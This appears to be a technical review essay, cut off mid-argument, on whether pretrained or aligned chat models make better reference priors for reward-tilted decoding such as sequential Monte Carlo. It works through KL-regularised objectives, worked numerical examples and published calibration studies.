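# Aligned chat models as reference distributions for probabilistic-inference decoding

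## Reward-tilted sampling, reference models and calibration

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Decoding uses these probabilities to produce text, most simply by sampling one token at a time. Some more elaborate decoders add a reward function, which scores responses for correctness, helpfulness or safety. They treat decoding as Bayesian inference, with the language model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and try to sample from the posterior without changing the model's weights.

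The reference model serves as the prior. It is often a chat model that its developer has already trained on human preferences or rewards, and sometimes the user has no other option. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a probabilistic-inference decoder for agents backed by models like GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, which outsiders can reach only through an interface. The decoder uses the black-box model itself as the prior.

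The choice of reference model deserves more attention than it gets, because faults in the prior carry over to the posterior, and preference training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. The reference can be the pretrained model, the aligned model, or the aligned model with its probabilities corrected. Few authors argue openly for any of these, so readers usually have to infer their view from what the work assumes, which model it uses and what it reports.

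### How developers train the models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text in a very large corpus. This quantity is called log-loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. This stage produces the pretrained model, p0, which many papers call the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss, but on prompts paired with responses that people wrote as demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that SFT is limited mainly because good demonstrations are expensive and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

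In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model r to their choices, usually assuming that annotators prefer response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

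Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is a kind of log-loss, and Liu and colleagues describe DPO as maximum likelihood for the preference labels. But the loss measures how well the model predicts which of two responses an annotator picked. No term compares the probability of a response with how often that response occurs or is right.

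Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the annotators with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. In RLVR, developers sometimes drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and omitted the penalty, in line with other recent work on reasoning models.

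Pretraining and SFT minimise log-loss on text, while RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise a reward or a preference objective. An "aligned model" can be the product of SFT, RLHF, DPO or RLVR, usually in combination, and it matters which of them were used.

### The reward-tilted distribution

The penalty in RLHF is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions π and p over responses x,

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)),

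which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With p_ref for the reference model and the prompt left out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref).

The number β sets the price, in reward, of moving away from the reference. One can find the best π without any training. Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) [log π(x) − log p_ref(x) − r(x)/β].

Now define a new distribution

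p\*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Its logarithm is log p_ref(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substituting that into the bracket gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals p\*. The unique optimum is therefore p\*, the reward-tilted distribution that these decoders are meant to sample from.

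Take two responses with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and give a reward of 1 to the second only. With β = 1 the tilted probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. With β = 0.5 they are 0.35 and 0.65, and with β = 0.25 the second response has 0.93. The same rule is easier to read as odds:

p\*(x)/p\*(y) = [p_ref(x)/p_ref(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

If the reference model's odds between two responses are off by some factor, the target's odds are therefore off by the same factor. The reward can outweigh this error, but it contains no information about whether the reference was right.

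Tilting a frozen reference can preserve or reweight its existing modes, the separate regions where the distribution concentrates, but it cannot create new ones (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*). By the odds formula, a response with a probability of one in a million under the reference needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β to become as likely as one that was almost certain.

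DPO follows from the same algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z, and the unknown log Z cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. A developer can then fit the language model directly to the preference labels. If RLHF reached its optimum, the aligned model is already a tilted version of its SFT model, and a decoder that uses the aligned model as its reference tilts the distribution a second time.

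### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave this formula its Bayesian reading. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O for "optimal" and set the probability of O = 1, given a response x, to exp(r(x)), with rewards at or below zero so that the result is a valid probability. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | O = 1) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)),

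which is the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1. In general the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood up to a constant, and a smaller β makes the evidence stronger.

In some cases the likelihood is the probability that a text has a real property. If r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. If r(x) is instead a reward model fitted to annotators' choices, O is a formal device that nobody observes, and β is a setting that someone chose. The formula is still correctly called a posterior, but the term describes anyone's actual knowledge more loosely.

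The reading explains why the penalty is there. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They argue that collapse matters even for translation or summarization, where one might want only the best output. A full distribution allows one to measure uncertainty, and methods that use all of it can improve on the single most likely output, which is frequently poor.

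Their separation of modelling from inference is more useful here. Modelling specifies the target distribution p\*, and inference approximates it. Training with a KL penalty does the inference by fitting a parametric model to p\*, which is variational inference, while a decoder does it by sampling. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. Choosing the reference is part of modelling, so even a perfect sampler will draw from the wrong posterior if the reference is a bad prior.

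The derivation holds for any p_ref, so it does not determine which model should be the prior, and papers differ in their choice. Korbak and colleagues describe it as a pretrained model, Liu and colleagues say it is typically the SFT model, and Hwang and colleagues use a finished commercial system as p_ref in the same equation. Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on design choices.

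### Sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-N

Computing p\* exactly would mean summing over every possible response to obtain Z, so practical methods approximate. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works on many partial responses at once, called particles. Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use it to speed up generation, with a small model drafting for a large one, but the loop they describe is the general one:

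1. Extend. Each particle grows by a token or a longer step, drawn from a proposal distribution. The proposal may be the reference model or something else.
2. Weight. The algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target.
3. Resample. When the weights have become too uneven, the algorithm draws a new set of particles in proportion to them, with replacement, and makes the weights equal again. Heavy particles multiply and light ones vanish.

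The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size (ESS), the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With N particles, it lies between 1 and N. Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an ESS of 1.9, so the set is equivalent to about two equally weighted samples.

Weighting is the difficult step for a reward-tilted target, because most rewards score a finished response and the algorithm must weight an unfinished one. The algorithm therefore needs an estimate of the reward still to come, called a twist function or a value function. Hwang and colleagues train a separate small model to provide this estimate. Given the right values, the weighted particles approach the posterior as their number grows.

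Best-of-N is a much simpler method, in which the decoder draws N complete responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no extra training and no access to the model's internal probabilities. N, rather than β, controls how strongly the procedure favors high reward. Liu and colleagues describe it as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output, and warn that a larger N also makes it easier to find responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The reference model affects the result only through the responses it supplies.

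### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition for a classifier that returns a prediction and a confidence. The classifier is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of correct predictions among all cases with confidence p is p. A classifier whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident.

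No finite test can check every confidence level, so researchers group predictions by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and 45 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 22 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on the questions, so a model can have a low ECE on trivia and a high one on mathematics.

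A model can have a low ECE and still be a poor model. A forecaster who gives the average rate of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use for planning a particular day.

Unlike a classifier, a chat model can give the same answer in different words. Asked for the capital of France, it can reply "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either string is not its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to each question, group them by answer, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Semantic calibration is the calibration of these shares. It is often the more relevant notion for reward-tilted decoding, because a reward for correctness treats all wordings of an answer alike and so acts on their combined probability.

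### Why log-loss favours honest probabilities

A probability is honest, as the term is used here, if it matches how often the event happens. If it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected log-loss of 0.611, one who says 0.9 has 0.765, and one who says 0.99 has 1.389, because a forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6 on a dry day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a case with the same 70% and contrasts log-loss with accuracy, which is the same for every forecast above 0.5 because they all predict rain.

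If the true distribution is p and the forecast is q, the expected log-loss is the entropy of p, which the forecaster cannot change, plus KL(p ‖ q). It reaches its minimum only when q = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) names cross-entropy as the canonical example. The RLHF penalty uses the KL arguments in the reverse order. Log-loss is averaged over what actually occurs, so a model incurs a large loss when it gives a low probability to something that happens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) therefore treats log-loss as a measure of coverage.

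No real model reaches the minimum loss, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the argument for imperfect models. It multiplies every text probability above some threshold by a common factor s, then normalises the distribution. The slope of the log-loss at s = 1 has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true frequency. If there is a gap, a small change in s lowers the loss, and training should already have made that change. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to answers. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could cut its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. They add the condition that the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write, since otherwise it cannot make the correction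 from the first token on.

Training with log-loss encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Guo and colleagues found that some image classifiers trained this way were badly overconfident on new images because they had overfitted the loss on their training data. In long texts, errors also accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes how this happens when a model trained to continue real text has to continue its own. A model that is calibrated for each next token can therefore be miscalibrated over a whole page.

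Maximising a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives a model no incentive to be calibrated. The expected reward is the sum, over answers, of the probability of giving the answer times the probability that it is right. This is linear in the model's probabilities, so the best policy always gives the answer most likely to be right, whether that likelihood is 99% or 40%. Damani and colleagues note that this reward is the same for a confident correct answer and a lucky guess. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that saying "I don't know" is never the best response on exams graded right or wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes the incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of RLVR.

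The reward causes the miscalibration, and changing it can fix part of the problem. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence with its answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward, so stating a calibrated confidence maximizes the expected reward. This calibrates the stated confidence, not the sampling probabilities that a decoder uses when it treats the model as a prior.

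### A running example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the pretrained model gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that over many prompts the model cannot tell apart from this one, the three answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Raising each probability to the power γ = 2.5 and normalising gives an overconfident model.

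| Answer | Pretrained model | Raised to the power 2.5 | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.842 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0493 | 0.149 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.00316 | 0.0095 |

The answers stay in the same order, but the odds of A against B rise from 2 to 5.7, and those of A against C from 6 to 88. If each answer is a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.4 would have the same effect, since dividing the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by 0.4 raises the probabilities to the power 2.5.

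The pretrained model has a lower expected log-loss than the overconfident one (0.898 against 1.140), but it earns less reward. A single draw from the pretrained model is correct 46% of the time, compared with 55% for the overconfident model and 60% for a model that always answers A. Training on a binary reward therefore pushes a model away from the calibrated distribution.

A KL penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the answer with the highest expected reward. With the pretrained model as the reference and β = 0.25, the best policy for this group of prompts multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the exponential of the answer's expected reward divided by β, and renormalizes. The results are 0.852, 0.128 and 0.019, which are close to the overconfident column. This is partly because of the choice of β, and a larger value would leave the probabilities nearer to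 the pretrained model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The overconfident model is a simplification. Alignment can also change which answer is most probable, or teach a model to respond in a form the pretrained model rarely used, and a single exponent cannot represent either change.

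## What alignment does to the calibration of a model's probabilities

The running example assumes a calibrated pretrained model and an overconfident aligned one. Researchers have compared real pairs of models since 2022, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels each option with a letter, and the model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives that letter as the next token.

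### Early measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic's pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely.

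Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a "helpful and harmless" RLHF policy trained from the same pretrained models and found that its calibration looked very poor. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. In the running example, the same temperature would exactly undo the sharpening, since the exponent there is also 2.5. The researchers had expected some collapse from reinforcement learning, but they warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot repair.

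OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) made the effect widely known. It plots the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The ECE rises from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI published no plot for the stages in between, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this tenfold increase came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

Meta released both the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, so outside researchers could compare their calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter model. They drew ten answers to each question from the chat version and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.151 on TriviaQA (trivia), 0.266 on SciQ (science exam questions)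 and 0.405 on TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions).

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their aligned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Every aligned model had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than its pretrained counterpart.

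They also noticed that the pretrained models could look badly calibrated for an unrelated reason. Without examples in the prompt, these models seldom began a response with a letter at all, so every option got a low probability and the models seemed underconfident. Five worked examples cured this. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of a response y to a prompt x into two factors,

p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) · p(F | x),

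where F is the format of the response. The second factor is the probability of answering in that format, and the first is the probability of the answer once the format is fixed. Ideally, alignment would change only the format, as worked examples do. He and colleagues found that it changed both factors, and that adding examples to an aligned model's prompt hardly reduced its overconfidence.

### Semantic calibration and its link to log-loss

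Multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people ask a model to do. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open questions by grouping sampled responses that gave the same answer. They also explained mathematically when calibration should appear.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its most common answer a total probability c, and let a be the share of them on which that answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every response carrying the top answer by exp(τ) and renormalise. This is a reward tilt like those in the previous section, with r/β = τ for the top answer and 0 for everything else. The expected log-loss changes by

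Δ(τ) = log(1 − c + c·exp(τ)) − aτ.

This function is convex and its slope at τ = 0 is c − a, so some small tilt lowers the loss if c differs from a, and no tilt does if c = a. For the model mentioned earlier, which is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best tilt is τ = −0.44, which reduces its confidence to 0.6 and lowers log-loss by about 0.023 per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version, which holds for any model and any way of grouping responses into classes. A model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers exactly when it has local loss optimality, meaning that no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, even when τ can depend on the confidence.

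Two further steps connect the theorem to real models, and for these the authors have only partial proofs. They assume that pretraining has already found every improvement that the model could easily learn. They then ask when this particular improvement is easy, given that a language model can only change its output one token at a time. To carry out the tilt, the model has to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

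1 − g + g·exp(τ)

and renormalise, where g is the probability that the response will end in the top answer if it continues with that token. This factor is the expected value of the exponentiated reward over all completions, in other words a twist function. This explains the earlier condition that the model must foresee its own answers, which is plausible for the capital of France. It is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that the model must work through before it reaches an answer.

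The account leads to three predictions. Pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR may be calibrated, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can break calibration even in a pretrained model.

To test this, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on pretrained and aligned models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with sizes from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used four question sets: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style math problems), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at temperature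 1.

Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger pretrained models tend to be better calibrated. Many of the aligned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

Developers usually change the data, the method and the length of training all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference between a pretrained and an aligned model. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore looked more closely at three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, since pretraining and SFT minimize log-loss while DPO optimizes a preference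 objective, but the comparison covers only one lineage and one DPO run.

Chain of thought had the predicted effect. On the mathematical sets, it made the pretrained models underconfident. If 60% of the samples for a problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.6. This pattern occurred on most GSM8K problems, so accuracy was close to 100% while confidence stayed well below it. Aligned models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

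The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism by training small add-ons for pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted accurately. This supports the idea that calibration depends on the model's ability to predict its answer.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

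Several studies found a different pattern of calibration damage from the one we would expect if log-loss protects calibration. In that case, SFT should be fairly harmless and the reward-based stages should do most of the damage.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the training stages on LLaMA-7B themselves. For SFT they used either Alpaca, whose instructions and responses were generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which was written by volunteers. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more so with further passes through the data. Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant, which the researchers attributed to Alpaca's less varied content. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant improved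 calibration, but later passes made it worse.

RLHF then did no significant further harm, but the experiment's design weakens this as evidence in RLHF's favour. The researchers started RLHF from an already miscalibrated model, the one trained for three passes over Alpaca. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones, and their SFT experiments show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. A longer run that trained all the weights, starting from a better calibrated model, could have produced a different result.

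*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) varied the model that RLHF started from. It measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so its numbers are not comparable with ECE. RLHF reduced the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when it started from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, but raised it from 0.0081 to 0.0102 when it started from a version that had been through SFT on about 12,000 demonstrations. SFT itself had cut the error by more than half, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues mostly found.

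The reward scores help explain the RLHF results. Calibration improved when RLHF started from the pretrained model, but that run did not significantly increase the reward. When RLHF started from the SFT model, the reward rose a good deal and calibration declined.

*SuperHF* proposes an alternative to RLHF that complicates this reading. The method repeatedly samples about 16 responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it with log-loss plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. From both starting points, this raised the reward and improved calibration (to 0.0158 and 0.0050), so a higher reward need not come with worse calibration. Mukobi and colleagues speculate that log-loss is the reason, but log-loss on selected responses only pushes a model to match the selection. The penalty may matter as much, because it is large wherever the new model gives a low probability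 to something the original model gave a high probability.

Later work again found that SFT harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models on MMLU with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned ones were visibly overconfident. They also ran SFT on three models with three datasets. After SFT on Alpaca, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.134 on MMLU, compared with 0.096 and 0.071 on the newer Tulu 3 and OpenHermes datasets. The figures for Llama 3 8B, in the same order, were 0.113, 0.050 and 0.038. Gemma 2 2B ended at about 0.34 or 0.35 on all three. Label smoothing, which replaces part of each training target with a uniform distribution, lowered the ECE in every case.

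These results are consistent with the argument from log-loss, which implies calibration only on data like the training data. SFT data consist of demonstrations, which contain little information about how often the model's own answers to exam questions are right. Huang and colleagues make a similar point by treating the exam questions as outside the SFT distribution. Repeated passes over a small dataset can also cause overfitting, which earlier made image classifiers overconfident. He and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models after each stage of alignment and found that both SFT and preference training increased confidence, whether or not accuracy improved.

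An SFT model's calibration as a prior for decoding therefore depends on how it was fine-tuned. It may be good after a short run on varied data and poor after three passes over synthetic instructions, so it has to be measured for each model.

### Measurements on newer models

By 2026, researchers were citing the loss of calibration as established. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, and attributes this to developers' habit of optimising for accuracy without measuring calibration.

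*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the most useful recent figures, from tests of six pairs of open models on MMLU. Earlier studies had usually tested aligned models in a chat format and pretrained models in plain text, so either the training or the format could have caused a difference in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each aligned model in both formats.

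| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, aligned, plain text | ECE, aligned, chat format | Error rate, aligned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

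On average, alignment training raised the ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. All six aligned models were more accurate than their pretrained versions, by 1.5 to 9 percentage points in the chat format, but their Brier scores (the mean squared error of the probabilities) were worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, like log-loss, so the aligned models' probabilities were worse forecasts overall.

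A model that put all its probability on one option every time would have an ECE equal to its error rate, shown in the last column. The Gemma models and the smaller Qwen model come close to this, so they put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question, whether or not it is right. The Llama models have an ECE of roughly half their error rate, and their confidence still varies meaningfully between answers. Aligned models can therefore provide very different priors, even when they were released within about a year of each other.

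*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports a contrary result for models that also take images. It compared LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on questions about pictures, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. However, LLaVA-1.5 builds on the chat model Vicuna, so its language model was already aligned before this fine-tuning, and the LLaVA-1.5 comparison does not measure the effect of aligning a pretrained language model.

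### Is an answer probability a belief?

There is good reason to doubt that any of these plots is evidence of damage. A pretrained model's probabilities forecast what text comes next, whereas an aligned model's probabilities describe what the model itself will do. Someone who thinks A is 80% likely to be right and must name one answer does best to say A every time, rather than A 80% of the time and B otherwise. A model that answers this way will look overconfident on a calibration plot, even if it has lost no information about how likely A is.

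The reward calculation in the previous section supports this, since the best policy for a right-or-wrong reward always gives the most probable answer. Tian and colleagues also attribute the effect to an objective that rewards giving the preferred answer over matching the frequencies of possible answers. The Gemma models' high ECEs are close to the values we would expect if the models put all their probability on one answer.

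If the objection is right, the lost information should be recoverable. The temperature result from Kadavath and colleagues is some evidence that it is, because a single temperature could not have restored calibration on three evaluations if RLHF had scrambled the model's relative confidence in different answers.

Tian and colleagues asked five aligned models to state their confidence and found that it was often better calibrated than the share of sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. On SciQ, asking for one guess with a probability lowered it only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with probabilities lowered it to 0.056, so listing alternatives seems to help. The improvement was less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat, and for Claude 1 on SciQ, a single stated probability was worse calibrated than the sampled one.

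Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether an aligned model reports its confidence as well as the pretrained model does. They showed each model the four options for a question one at a time and elicited, in three different ways, how likely each was to be correct. In the chat format, the aligned model did worse than its pretrained counterpart in all 18 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.173 before alignment and 0.414 after. This gap should not exist if alignment changed only the choice of answer and left an accessible belief untouched.

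The same study found that some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the researchers moved an identical answer from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's, the model's confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how they asked, and calibration generally improved. So the models retain some information that their ordinary responses don't show. It is hard to say how much, because every method of asking introduces its own bias.

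The objection is therefore partly right, since a poor calibration plot does not prove that a model has lost information. But it is a much weaker defense of using the aligned model as a prior. The decoder takes p_ref from the model's response probabilities, whatever they represent. If the model gives A an 80% chance when prompted for an estimate, but answers A 99% of the time, the decoder starts from odds of 99 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The better estimate helps only if someone extracts it and builds it into the reference, which is the aim of methods that correct an aligned model's probabilities.

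### From short answers to whole responses

Nearly all these studies measured either the probability of one letter or the share of samples with the same short answer. Reward-tilted decoding uses the probability of an entire response, and SMC also needs the probability of every partial response along the way.

Semantic calibration constrains only the total probability of each answer. In the running example, the pretrained model gives A a total of 0.6. It would be equally well calibrated if it gave 0.5 to a terse wording and 0.1 to a chatty one, or the reverse. The split does not matter if the reward depends only on correctness, but a reward model fitted to human preferences may also depend on tone and length, in which case the split affects the posterior. The calibration results do not show which split is right, and for many prompts, such as a request for a poem, it is unclear what a "right"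 frequency would be.

Small errors can also build up over a long response. Suppose the reference model overstates the odds between two responses by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction. At a single token, this only changes a probability of 0.500 to 0.512. Over the whole response, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 17,000, and the less favoured response needs a reward advantage of 9.8β to offset this. Real errors will partly cancel, but we can't tell how much from a low ECE on exam questions.

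The wording of the prompt is another source of error. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that paraphrases of the same question can produce very different distributions of answers. Pooling samples over several paraphrases gave uncertainty estimates that better separated right answers from wrong ones. A decoder normally conditions on only the user's wording, so its prior includes effects specific to that wording.

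The chain-of-thought experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues are the closest to the long responses that these decoders are often meant to improve, and they give the least support to a simple contrast between pretrained and aligned models. On mathematical problems, the pretrained models were underconfident, and the aligned models erred in different directions on different problem sets. The evidence that pretrained models are calibrated and aligned models are overconfident is strong for short, direct answers, but for long reasoning, anyone choosing a reference model would have to measure its calibration on the task at hand.

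## The case for a pretrained reference model

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, so if the prior is wrong, the posterior will be too, however well the decoder samples from it. Pretraining is the only stage that fits a model's probabilities to frequencies across a huge and varied body of text. On this view, the decoder should start from p0, and the reward should supply whatever else people want from a response. Papers that use a pretrained reference seldom spell out this reasoning.

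### A perfect sampler with the wrong prior

In the running example, the pretrained model gives A, B and C calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose an automatic checker raises a flag on 80% of the prompts where C is right, and on 10% of those where A or B is right. The likelihoods of a flag under A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 to 1 to 8. Expressed as a reward, r/β is log 8 ≈ 2.08 for C and 0 for A and B.

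Out of 1,000 such prompts, C is right on 100, and the checker flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 90 of the other 900. So C is right on 80 of the 170 flagged prompts, or 47%. Bayes' rule gives this figure with the pretrained model as the prior, but not with the overconfident one.

| Answer | Likelihood | Posterior, pretrained prior | Posterior, overconfident prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.353 | 0.789 |
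| B | 1 | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| C | 8 | 0.471 | 0.072 |

With the overconfident prior, C gets a probability of 7%, and the decoder answers A on 79% of the flagged prompts, although A is right on only 35% of them. More particles or a better twist function would not help, because 7% is the correct probability given that prior.

To make C as likely as A, the reward has to offset the difference in their log-probabilities. That difference is log 6 = 1.79 nats (units of natural logarithm) with the pretrained prior and log 88 = 4.48 nats with the overconfident one. The flag adds 2.08 nats, which is enough with the pretrained prior but less than half of what the overconfident prior requires.

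The same calculation can be written another way. If L is the likelihood and γ the sharpening exponent, then

p0^γ · L = (p0 · L^(1/γ))^γ.

An overconfident prior thus ranks the answers as a calibrated prior would if the evidence were weaker. Here the factor of 8 shrinks to 8^0.4, or 2.3. Dividing β by 2.5 compensates for this and makes C the top-ranked answer again, but with a probability of 64% instead of 47%. Anyone who tunes β on a benchmark may be making this correction without knowing it, which could be one reason why overconfident priors do less visible harm than one would expect from the table. However, a single β can correct every prompt only if alignment sharpened the prior equally for all of them.

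Tuning β does nothing when the reward is a hard constraint, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any power. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses constraints of this kind. Its target is a posterior with a language model as the prior and a likelihood of 1 for texts that satisfy the constraint and 0 for the rest. The prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the texts that pass. In the running example, if the constraint rules out A and allows B and C, C gets 25% with the pretrained prior and 6% with the overconfident one.

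### Counting the same evidence twice

There is a second argument for p0, which applies even if alignment did exactly what its formula says. Suppose the aligned model is the optimum of RLHF with reward r1 and penalty β1, starting from p0:

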